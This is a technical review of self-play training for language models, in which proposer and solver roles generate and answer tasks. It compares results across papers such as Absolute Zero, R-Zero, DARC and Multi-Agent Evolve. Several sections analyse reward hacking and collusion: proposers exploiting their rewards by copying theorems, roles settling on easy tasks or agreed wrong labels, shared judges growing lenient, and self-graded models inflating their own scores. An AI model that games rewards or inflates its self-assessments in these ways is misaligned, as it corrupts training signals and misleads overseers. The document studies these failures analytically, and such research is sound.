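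Zhao and colleagues required some new programs to build on earlier ones, hoping to make the tasks steadily harder. The proposer often used a different shortcut here, writing a new function that only returned the old one's result, which met the requirement without adding difficulty. This was probably because reusing an old function was the easiest way to satisfy the rule, although it resembles collusion through easy tasks. A proposer with its own weights could have learned to do the same.

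### How much proposer training adds

The table gives the 2025 results, in percent, for two 7B models. The overall score is the average of the coding and maths scores. None of the coding or maths benchmarks included tasks from training.

| Model and training | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, solver training only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
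| Qwen2.5-7B, both roles | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, both roles | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The Coder model's overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model in the comparison. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems. From the same starting point, Absolute Zero reached 46.8 without any curated problems.

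Solver training alone provided 5.6 of the 7.0 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained. Also training the proposer added only 1.4 points, mostly in maths. Zhao and colleagues don't estimate how much results vary between runs. They suggest the gain may have been small because the two tasks interfere with each other. In that case, proposer training would improve the tasks, but its updates to the shared weights would make the solver worse, and the 1.4 points would be the net effect.

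The experiment can't test this explanation. It also didn't fully freeze the proposer, because the model kept writing tasks with its current weights, so solver training could still change what it proposed. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) held the proposer at its initial behaviour and found that the solver did worse across models and benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the questions no longer becoming harder or more varied. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a solver facing a fixed proposer quickly reached a reward of about 0.9, which left it little to learn. Absolute Zero may have lost less without proposer training because its proposer could still improve through the shared weights, but these systems also differ in other ways.

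*Search Self-play* also trained the proposer alone. It attributes a partial recovery in that run to general tool-use skills the proposer learned, which happened to help the fixed solver. Such skills could help the solver directly only through shared weights. But if the proposer had started writing clearer tasks, even a solver with separate weights would have scored higher.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a proposer and solver as coupled only through the pool of training tasks and through the proposer's reward, which depends on the solver. With shared weights, gradient coupling is a third link. To first order, a proposer update of size η changes the solver's score on a fixed set of tasks by

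η g_P · g_S

where g_P is the proposer's role-wise gradient and g_S is the gradient of that score. A researcher could isolate this effect by saving the tasks from a full run and giving them, in the same order, to a second copy of the starting model that trains only as solver. Both copies would see the same tasks, so any consistent difference between them would come from the proposer's updates to the weights. None of these experiments includes such a run.

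### Task difficulty and entropy during training

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether Absolute Zero's tasks become harder during training. They took 800 deduction tasks from different stages and had two 7B models, one trained with Absolute Zero and one not, answer each task eight times. Tasks from later stages had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. Because the same two models answered tasks from every stage, changes in the solver can't explain the trend. This is good evidence against collusion through easy tasks, at least for deduction.

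The tasks also became more complex and more varied in the original experiments, although the reward had no term for either property. Zhao and colleagues compared programs that did the same thing and found that the proposer's versions were slightly more complex than the solver's. They think the proposer often made its code more convoluted, which would make a task harder but not necessarily more instructive.

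None of this shows that the proposer's reward caused the rise in difficulty. Solver training could have made the shared model better at writing programs, and the instruction to make tasks different from earlier ones could have led it to propose more complicated tasks. A run without proposer updates would show how far difficulty rises for these other reasons. Chae and colleagues did such a run with a 3B model but report only its entropy.

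Entropy here measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, averaged over its outputs. It fell during training at both model sizes, and the proposer's entropy stayed above the solver's throughout. That gap is easy to explain without coupling, since there are many ways to write a new program but usually few ways to answer a question about one.

The 3B model kept higher entropy when it received no proposer updates. Chae and colleagues think this is because training both roles doubles the optimization pressure. However, AdamW, the optimizer in Absolute Zero, scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so adding a second role's gradient doesn't simply double the change in the weights. The comparison also uses the model's overall entropy, which an untrained proposer would probably raise by staying less predictable, even if the solver behaved exactly as before. To show that proposer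 updates affect the solver, the researchers would need to compare the solver's own entropy in the two runs, but they separate entropy by role only for standard training.

About 45.7% of the 7B model's weights were the same after training as before it. This figure doesn't separate the roles either, so it can't show whether the roles interfere with each other.

Another of their experiments changed the proposer's reward to

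1 − 2|s − 0.5|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Below 50%, both roles gain from an easier task, and above 50% they disagree. Their combined reward peaks at a solve rate of 50%, exactly where the proposer's own reward does, so colluding would not lead them to trivial tasks. The change had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. A reward that gives the roles more in common therefore didn't make training collapse, but it didn't help either.

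The improvement may also be narrower than the benchmark scores suggest. Chae and colleagues found that self-play raised the chance of a correct answer when the model had only a few attempts. With many attempts, the original model did slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-play may mostly have made the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

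### CompassPlay: rewarding the direction of learning

Two tasks can have the same solve rate but teach the solver very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how learning from each task would affect the solver's answers to a fixed set of reference problems. Tasks expected to improve those answers score well.

The estimate uses the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the solver assigns a high probability to a correct solution. Let g be the gradient of this loss on a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient of the average loss L_ref on the reference problems. A small step that lowers the loss on the proposed task changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg. The reference loss then falls by

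L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η g · g_ref

A task can raise this dot product just by having a large gradient, even if it points no more closely in the useful direction. CompassPlay therefore rewards the cosine:

r = (g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|)

It gives this reward only to tasks that the solver solves in some but not all of eight attempts. Computing the score takes extra gradient calculations but no trial training runs. The score is an approximation, because the solver learns by reinforcement from its own attempts rather than by imitating a verified solution.

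In the coding experiments, the proposer and solver shared one Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model, and the training otherwise followed Absolute Zero. The reference set was 32 maths problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. The system recalculated g_ref as the weights changed. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the last quarter of training. The ranges are standard deviations across three runs.

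| Training | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only, one run | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Both roles, difficulty reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Both roles, CompassPlay reward | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

CompassPlay's average was higher than the difficulty reward's on all eight benchmarks. The gain was 1.5 points in coding (standard error about 0.4) and 2.7 points in maths (standard error about 1.8), so the maths result could be due to chance. The comparison also isn't quite equal, since CompassPlay's reward uses information from 32 human-written maths problems and the difficulty reward uses none.

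CompassPlay also uses more compute, at 95 GPU-hours for a full run compared with 71. When each method used about 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths.

The solver-only run is a check on the original ablation. Training the proposer with the difficulty reward added 1.9 points in coding but nothing in maths, whereas Zhao and colleagues found most of the benefit in maths. Each paper has only one solver-only run, so the benefit of training the proposer could easily be smaller than the variation between runs. In both papers, though, solver training accounts for most of the improvement. As in Absolute Zero, the solver-only model wrote its own tasks, using weights that changed as it learned to solve them.

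CompassPlay removes the direct opposition between the two roles' rewards. An easier task no longer lowers the proposer's reward as long as the solver fails at least once and the cosine stays the same. The combined reward is then r + s, which favours easy tasks, so separate credit for each role matters even more than with the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* does not report whether the coding tasks became easier, but the higher benchmark scores do not suggest that the solver learned less from the tasks.

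The method did produce a clear shortcut in a different experiment, where separate proposer and solver models worked on proofs in the formal language Lean. The proposer was given an already solved theorem, and the reference gradient came from that theorem's proof, so the easiest way to match the gradient was to propose the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, compared with less than 1% under the difficulty reward from iteration 40 onwards. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept copying below 0.5% between iterations 60 and 150. The two models shared no weights during training, so gradient coupling can't explain the copying, which came from the proposer exploiting its own reward.

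CompassPlay calculates only the effect on the solver, but the same gradient comparison could measure coupling in the shared coding model. If g_ref were computed from the proposer's expected reward instead of the maths problems, the dot product would estimate how learning to solve a particular task changes the model's ability to set new ones.

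## Easy tasks and agreed errors when the checks are weak

Absolute Zero uses Python to check both whether a task is valid and whether an answer is correct. *Survive or Collapse*, published in May 2026, weakens these two checks separately to find out which one keeps self-play stable. The proposer and solver shared one Qwen3-4B-Base model in every run.

### Data gating and reward grounding

The data gate controls which tasks enter the training pool. The strict gate, much like Absolute Zero's, admits only programs that finish and give the same output on two runs. With the gate off, any proposal that the training code can parse enters the pool, including programs that crash or give a different output on each run.

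With a grounded reward, the solver gets 1 if its answer matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. With an ungrounded reward, the solver makes 16 attempts at a task, and the reward for each attempt is the fraction of the 16 that gave the same answer. If nine attempts give one answer and seven give another, the nine get 0.56 each and the seven get 0.44 each, so training makes the more common answer even more common, whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 attempts agree, the model learns nothing more from that task.

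The proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate. For a grounded proposer, the solve rate counts answers that match Python's output, while for an ungrounded one it counts answers that match the output the proposer claimed for its program. An ungrounded proposer can therefore raise its reward by claiming a wrong output, because correct answers then count as failures. The false claim doesn't affect the solver's reward.

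The researchers tested seven combinations on two tasks. One was to predict what a Python program prints. The other used a tiny 15-operator language that the model had never seen, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy in percent. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the tiny language.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Tiny language |
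|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71 | 61 |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 67 | 63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.7 | 18 |

On the Python task, the gate mattered far more than the rewards. Making both rewards ungrounded lowered accuracy by only 4 points when the gate was on, but accuracy fell below 1% when the gate was off, whatever the rewards were.

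Rewarding agreement could raise accuracy from 14% to 67% because a correct answer can be the most common one even when it is rare, as long as the wrong answers differ from each other. Rewarding agreement then reinforces the correct answer. A program with no stable output has no correct answer to reinforce, so the model can only settle on an arbitrary answer.

Grounded solvers failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs with ambiguous output, which depended on random ordering, side effects or the way Python displays decimals. The solvers could learn little from a reward based on that output.

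The paper's claim that no reward prevents collapse without the gate is too broad. In the tiny language, both runs with a grounded solver stayed near their starting accuracy with the gate off. The paper explains that the interpreter acts as a gate there because it can't produce an ambiguous output. The test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the 58% in one of these runs is hardly different from the 60–63% with the gate on. The clear result for this task is that an ungrounded solver collapses without a gate.

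### Whether the collapse was collusion

One of the collapsed runs had rewards that would favor collusion. It paired a grounded proposer with an ungrounded solver on the Python task, and within about 200 steps the solver's attempts agreed almost completely while almost none were correct. The solver's reward was therefore close to 1. By the paper's formula, the proposer's reward would also be close to 1, since the proposer is rewarded whenever the solver is wrong. Absolute Zero avoids this by giving the proposer no reward for a task that the solver never gets right.

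But the same incentive was present with the gate on. All 16 attempts at a valid program can agree on the same wrong answer, which would reward both roles just as much. Training with those rewards and the strict gate still reached 67%. The incentive to collude was therefore not enough to cause the collapse, which also required invalid tasks in the pool.

The paper also reports that this run collapsed faster than the one in which both roles were ungrounded, and calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. It attributes the faster collapse to the grounded proposer's clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver reaches a false consensus more easily. But elsewhere it says that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. In the tiny language, the run with the grounded proposer also ended at a higher accuracy, 38% compared with 18%. The difference in speed may be real,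 but the explanation needs a direct test.

### How much leakage training can tolerate

The researchers then let some failing programs through a gate that still admitted every valid one. The leak rate ε is the probability that the gate admits a failing program. It differs from the share of bad tasks in the pool, which also depends on how many failing programs the proposer writes. Both roles were ungrounded in these runs.

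At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate Python problems barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. It was still 65.1% at ε = 0.20, but only 0.4% at ε = 0.40. In that last run, a broader score that included easier and less closely related problems was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%. A developer who watched only the broader score would have missed the near-total collapse on the trained task.

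In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps before ε rose to 0.05. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, then fell to 42.0% at step 450, when the strict run had 67.4%. The paper concludes that leakage does harm even after training has stabilised. But the same leak rate applied from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point, so either late leakage is much worse than early leakage or results vary a lot between runs. The paper doesn't determine which explanation is right.

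Even with a strict gate, accuracy eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, and accuracy levelled off once the model had learned what it could from the stored tasks. The paper attributes the shortage of new tasks to proposals that no longer matched the solver's level. This is another way a proposer can become useless without helping the solver.

### R-Zero: two copies and no answer key

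Every run in *Survive or Collapse* shared weights, so the paper can't show whether sharing contributed to the failures. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because it has the same kind of proposer (which it calls a Challenger) and solver, but trains them as separate copies of one base model. The copies take turns, with one frozen while the other trains.

R-Zero writes maths questions and has no program to check the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match this label, the proposer earns

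1 − 2|p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half the answers agree. Chae and colleagues tried the same formula in Absolute Zero, but there Python decided which answers were correct. In R-Zero, p measures agreement, so a badly worded question with two plausible readings can split the solver evenly and earn the full reward.

After each round of proposer training, R-Zero generates 8,000 questions and keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

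Several failures appeared even though the roles shared no trained weights. The similarity penalty is meant to prevent repetitive questions, and removing it lowered the average maths score from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the agreement filter lowered the maths score to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7, close to the untrained model's 26.3. Huang and colleagues suggest that the filter also removes many ambiguous questions and unreliable labels.

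Performance also declined when training ran too long. The 4B model's maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues describe this as collapse, although every model stayed well above its starting score.

The solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, with GPT-4o's answers as the reference. Because the same solver answered both sets, the later questions must have been harder for it, or at least less clear, so the questions did not drift towards trivial ones.

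R-Zero also shows that proposer training can help without transfer through shared weights. A 4B solver averaged 45.0 in maths when trained on questions from an untrained proposer and 49.9 when the proposer was trained too. For the 8B model, the averages were 52.1 and 53.7.

### How a shared misconception becomes a label

Suppose the proposer asks what happens to a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. It ends 4% lower, but a common mistake is to think it returns to where it started. If six of the solver's ten answers make this mistake and the other four are correct, the wrong answer becomes the label.

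The agreement is 0.6, so the proposer earns 0.8 and the question passes the filter. The solver earns 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the correct one. If the same split appears during training, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

After a few updates, perhaps nine of the ten answers are wrong. The filter then rejects the question for being too easy, and the proposer would earn only 0.2 for asking it again. The model now gives the wrong answer with confidence, and little in the training loop would bring the question back.

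Extra votes can't fix this, because they make the model's most likely answer more certain to win, which helps only if that answer is correct. If there are two likely answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

This is an agreed error, but the two roles have not coordinated. The solver alone produces the wrong majority answer, and the proposer would get the same reward for a question with a correct majority answer and the same level of agreement. Training two copies of the model separately doesn't remove the problem, because both start with the same misconceptions. A labeller from a different model family might catch the errors it doesn't share.

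Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy on 200 questions from each round, again using GPT-4o's answers as the reference, and found that it fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. GPT-4o's own mistakes on hard or ambiguous questions could explain some of this drop. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) avoids that problem by using answers checked by people, and still reports a drop from 83% to 65% over five rounds. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 70% to 35% over five rounds.

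Harder questions probably account for much of the decline in label accuracy, and *AERO* gives the same explanation. In R-Zero, the final solver scored 50.5% on the last set of questions and the untrained model scored 44%, so the solver was improving while its labels became less reliable. The solver's training also matters somewhat. In *Learning What to Practice*, label accuracy on the same fifth-round questions was 72% when the solver also trained with a memory built from its past errors, and 65% when it did not.

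*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a follow-up to R-Zero, also rewards the proposer when several variants of the solver disagree. This could expose a mistake that only one variant makes, but not one that they all share, and ambiguous questions may also earn the extra reward. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train the proposer. The solver's own answers still supply the labels, so agreed errors remain possible even without a second trained role to collude with.

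### DARC: a proposer chasing a moving target

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, look at another source of instability, which is that the solver keeps changing while the proposer tries to match its level. In their simplified model, a single number τ gives the difficulty of a task and another number φ gives the solver's ability. The logistic function σ gives the probability that the solver succeeds:

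v = σ(φ − τ)

The proposer tries to minimise |v − 0.5|, so its ideal task has τ = φ.

Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the tasks' difficulty is 0.3. The solver succeeds 42.6% of the time, so the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.2. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 0.5. It would now solve the old tasks 55.0% of the time, and it solves the new ones 57.4% of the time. The easier tasks suited the solver before training, but they move the trained solver's success rate further from the target.

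Fan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the task difficulty lies between the solver's old and new abilities and the proposer takes a small enough step. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that coupled self-play is inherently unstable, because it covers only one step and only tasks within that range. If the proposer matched the previous solver exactly each round and the solver always improved by 0.5, the solve rate would stay at 62%. The tasks would always be slightly too easy, but the difficulty wouldn't oscillate.

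The same model does allow tasks to become trivial. The slope of the proposer's objective has size v(1 − v), which is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the tasks become easier. With a step size of α, the proposer can therefore raise the difficulty by at most about α/4 per round. If the solver improves faster than that, the tasks become easier for it, which weakens the proposer's gradient and widens the gap. Eventually the tasks would be too easy for the solver to learn from, and training would stall. An observer would see what looked like leniency, though the cause would be the proposer adapting too slowly.

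None of this depends on shared weights, since the model gives the proposer and the solver separate parameters. The instability comes from distributional coupling. With shared weights, the proposer's step would also change φ, an effect the model leaves out.

Fan and colleagues looked for the instability in practice by rerunning R-Zero and testing the solver from each round on the questions from every round. The fourth proposer's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again. This fits an overcorrecting proposer, but it could also be ordinary variation between rounds, since there was only one run.

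Each solver's accuracy on the questions written for it averaged only 44.3% and didn't converge to 50%, which they also take as a sign of instability. But R-Zero aims for 50% agreement, not 50% accuracy. The correct answer can't be more common than the most common answer, so accuracy on each question can't exceed agreement. If some labels are wrong, accuracy should be below 50% even when the proposer hits its target exactly.

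### What decoupling changes

DARC trains the proposer and the solver one after the other. The proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question based on the document. A fixed base model then attempts the question. If D is its success rate and T is the target, the proposer earns

1 − |D − T|

or −1 if a separate judge model finds that the question isn't based on the document. The fixed solver gives the proposer a target that doesn't move, so the reversal can't occur.

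Once the proposer has finished training, it writes up to 60,000 questions, and the solver works through them from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can read the source document answers each question eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the solver in training, which sees only the question. This setup is meant to make the labels more reliable, but the labeller has the same weights as the solver and may share its mistakes.

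The table shows average scores on nine reasoning benchmarks. SPICE is a self-play system that also bases its questions on documents, but its proposer and solver keep adapting to each other.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.6 | 35.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

DARC's average gain over the untrained models is 10.9 points, but most of this probably doesn't come from decoupling. The fairest comparison is with SPICE, which Fan and colleagues reran with DARC's prompts and documents, and DARC's advantage over it is only 2.0–2.4 points. The documents themselves help a lot, since ordinary training to predict their next word raised the 4B model's maths average from 53.1 to 62.9, compared with 66.7 for DARC.

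The labelling method contributed less. Using labels from a solver that couldn't see the document lowered the 4B model's maths average by 1.7 points and its general reasoning average by 0.5. On questions where prompts with and without the document gave different results, the 4B model did better with the document only 50.9% of the time. With long documents, this fell to 39.2%.

Fan and colleagues also trained an 8B solver on questions from the 4B proposer. The solver averaged 70.9 in maths, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with an 8B proposer. This works like a cross-play test and shows no sign that the questions suit only one solver. But DARC gives the roles little chance to develop a private convention, because the proposer never trains against the solver that learns from it. The missing experiment would keep DARC's documents and labelling method but let the proposer adapt to the current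 solver.

### Filtering by solve rate in OPT-Zero

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, use stronger checks with a shared model. The proposer in their system, OPT-Zero, writes an optimization problem, such as planning a factory's production, both in words and as a mathematical model. Optimization software such as Gurobi computes the best value. The solver sees only the description in words and has to write its own mathematical model and code to reach the same value.

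Before a problem enters the pool, the solver attempts it several times. The training code discards problems that the solver gets right every time or never, and limits how many can have the same type, direction (minimising or maximising) and numbers of variables and constraints. The proposer can therefore still be rewarded for an easy or repetitive problem, but such problems can't dominate the solver's training. The proposer's reward depends mainly on whether its problem is valid and how richly the constraints interact. It doesn't depend directly on whether the solver succeeds, so the proposer has little incentive to make problems easy.

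These checks can still miss an agreed error. Gurobi solves the proposer's mathematical model, not the description. If the two don't match, a solver that reads the description correctly will get a different value from Gurobi's. When this happens on every attempt, the filter removes the problem. But if the solver, which shares the proposer's weights, misreads the description in the same way the proposer miswrote it, it may reach Gurobi's value and the problem may stay in the pool.

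The model averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks when both roles were trained, 75.1% without proposer training, and 72.9% without the stored pool of problems. None of the main ablations removes only the solve-rate filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

The experiments provide some evidence of helpful gradient coupling. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the solver, the proposer also became more likely to write code that correctly solved its own problems. The proposer had received no updates of its own, so the improvement probably came through the shared weights, although better example problems in its prompt may have helped.

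### A student project with tasks that were too easy and too hard

Allen and Stäblein report both kinds of drift in *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a student project from a 2026 Stanford course. They trained two separate copies of a 0.5B Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program checks whether a puzzle has a solution and whether an answer is correct.

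In one run, the proposer had a high learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weak penalty of 0.001 for drifting from its starting point. Its puzzles became so easy that the solver almost always solved them. In another run, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a penalty of 0.02, the puzzles stayed too hard. On steps with usable puzzles, the solver succeeded only 17% of the time, while the target was 40%.

Allen and Stäblein attribute the difference to how aggressively the proposer trained, but the runs also differed in other ways. The first run gave a fixed reward for any puzzle with a solve rate between 5% and 75%, while in the second the reward increased as the solve rate got closer to 40%. Half of the second solver's training puzzles also came from a fixed dataset.

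The second run also had a bug. The code rounded the number of solvable puzzles down to a multiple of eight, so the proposer received no reward when it wrote fewer than eight of them, which happened on 71% of steps. After the students fixed the bug, the solve rate rose to around the target with the same learning rate and drift penalty, so those two settings alone can't explain why the puzzles had been too hard.

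The repaired run solved 45.5% of test puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 54.7% for ordinary training on a fixed dataset. These numbers are rough because there were only 50 test puzzles and one run of each kind. Even after supervised training on about 400,000 examples, only about 20% of the proposer's puzzles had a solution, so many of its unsound tasks came from a lack of skill.

The run with easy puzzles looks most like collusion because the solver succeeded almost every time, but the proposer's reward fell to zero. The puzzles were now outside the rewarded range of difficulty, and with no reward for any of them, the proposer had no signal to move it back toward harder ones.

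## Lenient grading when the same model also judges: Language Self-Play and Multi-Agent Evolve

A program can check an answer to a Countdown puzzle, but not an essay or a piece of advice. Self-play on open-ended tasks therefore needs a judge, usually a language model that scores each answer. If the score counts towards both roles' rewards, both roles gain from a higher score, even if the answers are no better.

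### What a shared quality score changes

Suppose a solver earns r for its answer and the challenger that set the task earns −r, so the game is zero-sum. Adding a quality score q to both rewards gives

solver: r + q

challenger: −r + q

total: 2q

The r terms cancel, so the roles' combined reward depends only on q. In the zero-sum game, the challenger always gains from a task that lowers r, but with the quality score, it gains from an easier task whenever that task raises q by more than it raises r. Suppose a hard question leads to r = 0.3 and q = 0.5, and a bland one to r = 0.6 and q = 0.9. The challenger earns 0.2 for the hard question and 0.3 for the bland one, while the solver's reward rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

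Crediting each role separately doesn't remove this incentive, because q is part of each role's own reward. The shared interest is harmless if only better questions and answers can raise q, but it can lead to collusion if the roles find other ways to raise it.

### Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) train one Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model as both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which follows them. A separate reward model scores several answers to each instruction. The solver's baseline is the average score for that instruction, and the challenger's reward is the negative of that average. Both roles update the same weights, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model.

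In some experiments, this zero-sum version, called LSP-Zero, eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver often learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code didn't help.

To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added the quality score. The frozen copy of the starting model reads the instruction and the answer and awards up to seven points, two for a clear instruction and five for an answer that is understandable, complete, well organised and likely to please the user. They report that with this score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely".

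Training can't make this judge more lenient, because its weights never change. But the roles can still learn what it rewards, and none of the seven criteria explicitly requires the answer to be true. In one published sample, the solver describes a submarine and claims that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times greater than at sea level, when it is about 11 times the surface pressure. The paper doesn't give that answer's score, but a fluent answer with such a mistake could earn most of the points.

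The quality score had at most a small benefit in the benchmark results. Kuba and colleagues compared each trained model with the original on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4o to pick the better answer. The original model wins a third of the time against itself, because wins, ties and losses are equally likely. Models trained from the original won 40.1% of the time with LSP-Zero and 40.6% with the quality score, compared with 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on instructions from the existing Alpaca dataset. When self-play continued from that 40.9% model, the win rate was 40.0% with LSP-Zero and 43.1% with the quality score. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and even the 3.1-point gap could be partly due to chance.

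The shared score may have influenced the challenger. The full method did worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, and Kuba and colleagues think this is because their algorithm favours structured, orderly instructions, which the quality score rewards. However, the published sample instructions became more demanding during training. An early one is to explain how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ, and a later one is to create a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Three samples are little evidence, but they don't suggest that the challenger was making its tasks easier.

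### Multi-Agent Evolve

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using one Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model as proposer, solver and judge. Let Q be the judge's score for a question and S its average score for the solver's answers, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Role | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proposer | One third each for Q, for difficulty (1 − S) and for correct formatting |
| Solver | Half for the judge's score and half for correct formatting |
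| Judge | Correct formatting only |

Leaving out the formatting terms, the proposer's and solver's average rewards add up to

(Q + 1 − S)/3 + S/2 = 1/3 + Q/3 + S/6

The total rises with both scores, so the proposer and solver would jointly gain from a generous judge. But the judge gets the same reward for a well-formatted 2 as for a well-formatted 9, so nothing directly rewards it for generosity or accuracy.

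A judge that raised every score by the same amount would have little effect on the updates. The proposer would gain as much on quality as it lost on difficulty. The solver would earn more for every answer, but subtracting its baseline would remove the increase. The larger risk is that higher scores would let worse questions through the question filter, which admits only those that score at least 0.7.

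The judge can still change through gradient coupling, because all three roles update the same weights. A solver update can make the judge stricter or more lenient. For example, an update that makes the model more likely to write a false claim may also make it more likely to accept that claim when grading. A researcher could test for this by having every checkpoint grade the same answers, but the paper's main results include no such test.

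Chen and colleagues give the judge a strict rubric. The judge has to explain its reasoning before scoring, and any factual or logical error limits an answer to 3 out of 10. They also take the steady growth of the question pool as a sign that quality stayed high. But the judge decides which questions enter the pool, so a judge that was becoming more lenient could produce the same growth.

One published example of a highly rated question asks which of four salt-water mixtures best soothes a sore throat while avoiding bitterness and keeping a neutral pH. Two of the options add baking soda, which makes water alkaline, and the question gives no clear basis for choosing between them. Under the rubric, an ambiguous question should not get a top score.

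### What the ablations show about the judge

The full system raised the average score on 22 benchmarks from 55.3 to 59.9. It started with 967 real questions without answers, which the proposer used as examples about half the time. The table shows the results when Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time. The held-out benchmarks are those unrelated to the starting questions.

| Run | All benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
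|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9 | 44.0 |
| No solver training | 57.8 | 41.7 |
| No proposer training | 57.9 | 42.2 |
| No judge training | 57.2 | 39.9 |
| No question filter | 56.2 | 33.1 |
| No format reward | 59.4 | 44.0 |

Removing the filter did the most damage. This is evidence against extreme leniency, because if the judge approved every question, removing the filter would change nothing.

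The run without judge training doesn't show whether the judge became lenient, because the other two roles still updated the shared weights and could have changed the judge's grading. A better control would use a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, as Language Self-Play does.

The large benefit from judge training is also odd, because the judge's only reward was for formatting. If the judge also lost that reward in the run without a format reward, it had no reward to learn from, and that run should have matched the one without judge training. Instead, it scored 2.2 points higher. Either the judge kept its format reward, or results vary enough between runs to explain most of the differences between the role ablations.

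The run without solver training is more informative about shared weights. It scored 2.5 points above the untrained model, even though the solver received no updates of its own. Some of this gain could be better use of the answer tags, but all of it must have come from training the proposer and judge.

### Training the judge to be lenient

Generous grades can have three causes, each with a different remedy. The most direct is a reward that depends on the grade the judge gives. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. That grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the reward depended only on the true score.

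On a summarisation task, grades exceeded true scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't. The true score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Even a good summary rarely scores close to 1 on ROUGE, so some of the 0.55 may reflect a mismatch between the scales instead of overconfidence. The difference between the conditions, about 0.37, is better evidence that using the grade as the reward inflated it.

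On the same task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed low, at about 0.05. Under an external reward, its true score was about 0.20. The inflation was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. For classifying film reviews, it was about 0.20.

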